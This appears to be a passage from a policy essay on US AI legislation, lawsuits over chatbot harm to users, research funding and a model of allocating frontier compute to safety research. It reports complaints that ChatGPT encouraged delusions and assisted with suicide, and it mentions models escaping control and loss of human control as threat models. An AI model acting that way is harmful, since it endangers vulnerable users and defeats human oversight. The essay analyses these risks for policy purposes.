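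These bills would do little for interaction research. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which describes the original July version, defines a catastrophic risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon, a serious crime committed without human oversight, or a model escaping control. The definition would not cover 60 suicides that a chatbot contributed to in separate conversations over a year. The SAFE AI Act's liability rules apply to unintended actions against third parties, and a chatbot's own user isn't obviously a third party. The act's safety standards could cover harm to users, but only if officials decided to include it.

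Even supporters of strict rules tend to put catastrophes first. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, asked the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. They wrote that further protections for children who use chatbots deserve attention, but did not include them in the minimum they asked for.

State laws have a similar focus. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, California requires developers to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments before releasing a frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that New York's law and a bill passed in Illinois have much in common with California's.

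To spare small companies, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would place its heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development. But the act would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, more of the dangerous ones will fall below a fixed threshold. The act would not cover a companion app built on a small model.

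The penalties might also encourage paperwork more than safety. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, which is small for a company worth trillions. The auditors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a company could pass that test either by making the model safer or by describing its benefits more optimistically.

### What lawsuits over harm to users could change

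Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. They borrowed their consumer-protection approach from a case between New Mexico and Meta, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

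Such suits make harm to users expensive for companies, which changes the reward that the release bills mostly leave alone. Even a small expected liability might be enough. In the earlier example, a safeguard costs a company $10 million and prevents $100 million of harm, of which only $5 million would have fallen on the company. The company would buy the safeguard if it expected courts to make it pay for just over 5 percent of the remaining $95 million.

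Lawsuits can also produce evidence about how AI affects people. Courts can make a company hand over its internal research, and a settlement could require the company to run trials of its product's effects. But lawsuits follow the most visible and severe cases. People don't sue over smaller effects, such as a drop of a fifth of a standard deviation in satisfaction with their friends after three weeks of using a flattering chatbot.

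The courts have yet to decide whether OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading, whether ChatGPT caused the harm, and what the company must do if it loses. They may also have to decide how far the law protects a chatbot's answers as speech. Londoño raises another open question, which is whether a company that makes a false safety claim remains liable after the government has cleared its model. If clearance protected companies from lawsuits, passing a test for biological weapons could protect a company from claims about suicide, which the test did not cover.

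After a case about misleading claims, a company can avoid another by making the product match its description or by describing the product more cautiously. Courts or legislators could make companies less afraid to study dependence among their users by treating a registered and published trial as evidence of care. Damages affect companies unequally. A $100 million settlement would bankrupt most small makers of companion apps, while OpenAI could pay it easily.

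### Paying for research that companies avoid

Grants pay for neglected work without anyone having to prove wrongdoing. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, written partly to guide research funding, would direct some of that money to research on how AI affects people. For mental health, it recommends trials with a gradual rollout, better ways to measure whether models reinforce harmful beliefs, fast and broad screening for unknown risks before release, and monitoring that can identify vulnerable users. For biological weapons, it recommends uplift studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk.

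The Consensus also describes the science of preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as comparatively mature, so more research would help less there than in other areas. It says the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, limited adoption, and safeguards that others can easily remove. A law could do more than another research grant to set common standards and increase adoption.

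Large trials are expensive compared with public budgets. By the earlier estimate, a laboratory trial with 430 people per group would cost about $2.5 million in wages, so six would use up CAISI's $15 million. With $100 million, the agency could run several a year and keep most of the money for other work.

A shared facility could make better use of the same money. Lack of time, funding and participants were the top three barriers in Bo and colleagues' survey, and a standing panel of volunteers would reduce all of them. With the panel and an approved general protocol, a facility could save most of the time a study spends on approval and recruitment, though it would not shorten the follow-up. Small developers would gain the most, because they could test a product without building a research department, and a shared facility is one of the few measures here that would help them compete with large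 firms.

Prizes suit problems with a clear answer, so they tend to favour work on models, just as benchmarks do. A funder could avoid this by first paying for a six-month trial of several chatbots, keeping the results secret, and offering a prize for the short automated test that best predicts how dependent each chatbot's users became. That would give researchers who like benchmarks a reason to care how chatbots affect people.

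Funders can discourage token questionnaires and capability work relabelled as safety research by asking applicants to report how closely their safety metric correlates with general capability, and to state in advance which effect on people they will measure. But companies control the unreleased models and the chat records, and funders can't use a grant to make companies share them.

### Who should pay for more safety compute

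Companies could do far more safety research without new money by moving computing power to it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether companies should take that computing power from customer use or from capability research.

Gan uses the same 18-month scenario as in the race between three laboratories, with computing power doubling every six months. The laboratory starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. The danger is a permanent loss of human control. Half of it builds up with time and half with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge, which reduces all later danger, grows at a speed of

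speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

The constant ½ stands for what a laboratory learns without dedicated computing power, for example by studying models already in use. Because of the square root, extra computing power has diminishing returns. Knowledge grows 21 percent faster when the safety share doubles to 10 percent, and 36 percent faster when the share nearly triples to 14.8 percent.

A regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5 percent of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. This allows a constant safety share of 14.8 percent and reduces the customers' share to 35.2 percent. The extra knowledge makes the final model about 43 percent less dangerous than it would have been under the original split. Doing more of the safety work early is better still, because early knowledge protects against more of the later danger.

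With the work front-loaded in this way, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it starts lower. Gan calculates the probability as 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the period. The two improvements are nearly the same because H falls by about half in both cases.

Taking computing power from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need when it ends. If customers could use all of those chips, taking computing power from customers instead removes more danger per unit of service lost (0.084, compared with 0.062 when it comes from research). If customers could use none of them, taking it from research removes 0.111 per unit and is the better choice. The two options are equal when customers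 end up with 63.5 percent of the computing power.

The answer also depends on how laboratories divide their chips. Gan finds that capability research becomes the cheaper source if its starting share is above about 64 percent. According to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. This suggests that capability research is the cheaper source, but the case is not clear, because some of that 73 percent must go to things other than capability research, such as internal use. Gan also cites Anthropic's statement that safety received about 6 percent of its research computing power during one week of 2026, which is lower than the 9 percent implied by Gan's starting split.

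Like the 75 percent figure, the productivity of safety research in this model comes from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan sets this productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent. If safety research is much less productive than that, extra computing power will achieve much less. The model therefore can't be used to show that safety research works.

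The model also has only one laboratory, which always follows the rules, and a regulator who can see how the laboratory uses every chip. Competition is represented only by a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. In Gan's other model, where three laboratories race, a higher safety share made them race harder, which cancelled part of the benefit.

### What counts towards a safety quota

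Gan notes that Bengio and other researchers called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of the computing power that Gan's laboratory uses for research would be about 18 percent of its total computing power. By Gan's equations, the laboratory would finish less than two months late if all of the increase for safety came from capability research.

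A regulator can check some of how a laboratory uses its computing power, because chips are easy to count and cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is much harder, and a quota gives a laboratory a reason to label capability work as safety work. Suppose a rule moves computing power from customers until safety has 15 percent, but a third of the "safety" work really advances capability. Customers lose as much service as they would if all of it were safety work, but safety knowledge grows only 21 percent faster than at the start, instead of 37 percent. Capability research has 55 percent of the computing power, and the laboratory finishes about half a month early.

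Applying the same percentage to every company would also favour established ones. A company with many customers can take the computing power from what it uses to serve them, without slowing its research, while a start-up with few customers has to take it from capability research and falls further behind.

A compute quota for safety research would produce little evidence about people, because studies of people need participants and months of follow-up more than they need chips. A budget rule would be more useful here, since money can pay for participants and follow-up.

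### How this compares with slowing down

If customers pay for the safety share, capability research stays on its original schedule. Slower development gives safety research more time, but it also prolongs exposure to the danger that builds up each month. Development is also hard to slow. If Gan's laboratory halves its capability research, it finishes only 4.1 months late, because research speed falls by less than half and its computing power keeps growing.

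That growth makes another plan possible. A laboratory that spends a year on safety has four times the computing power by the end. It can then follow its original schedule a year late, using an eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of half, and much of the rest for safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* estimates that such a plan would leave an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, even if safety research were only just productive enough for the plan to meet its limits. Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service.

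A foreign rival makes such patience riskier. The companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country that slows down while a follower does not. If the leader cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the best share when there is no foreign rival, the follower overtakes it after about 13.6 months. A rule that gives 5 percent to capability research, 25 percent to safety and the rest to customers does better, with a 41 percent probability of catastrophe worldwide. About three quarters of that risk comes from the follower, which the leading country's laws cannot control.

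American lawmakers have begun to consider limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", and Hashim and colleagues point out that the act could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Officials would have to measure growth to enforce a limit on it. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track the extent to which AI systems develop their successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents this bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

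Slower development would do more for research on people than a safety quota would. If companies replaced their models every 18 months instead of every six to nine, a year-long trial could finish while the model it tested was still in use. But the foreign-rival rule gives 70 percent of computing power to customers, which would also let people use current chatbots far more. Any harm from long use would have more time to develop, in more people, so regulators who slowed development would have a stronger reason to require those trials.
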